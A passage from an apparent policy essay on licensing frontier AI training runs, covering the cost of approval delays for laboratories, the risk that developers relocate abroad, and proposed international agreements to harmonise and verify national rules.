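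This reply is expensive for the laboratory. If it has rented 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, waiting 30 days costs it $72 million. Refunding its fees would cover little of that, and compensating it in full would give officials a new reason to approve. A court can't help much either if nobody has a reliable test for the hazard. The law therefore has to decide who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty. For the large training run, it should probably be the laboratory, because a mistake there may be impossible to reverse.

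### Developers can move abroad

The Legislative Analyst's Office said companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the California initiative, though it considered this uncertain. A laboratory of 60 people can move more easily than a company with its own data centres.

A country with many customers can require a licence from any developer that sells there, wherever it trains its models. It can also work with other countries. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, supported by an agreement to control the spread of advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) discusses ways to confirm facts about a training run, such as how much computing power it used, without exposing the developer's secrets. *International Agreements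 on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several other proposals for cooperation.

Access to customers is the stronger incentive for now, because the international arrangements are still proposals. It does not work on a developer that trains in a country outside any agreement and keeps the model for its own use or publishes the weights. A national licence can't prevent either, and it may even increase the risk if its conditions drive careful laboratories to such countries. The authority could try to keep them by giving free early advice and deciding licence applications on time, but a laboratory that objects to inspection itself would still have a reason to leave.
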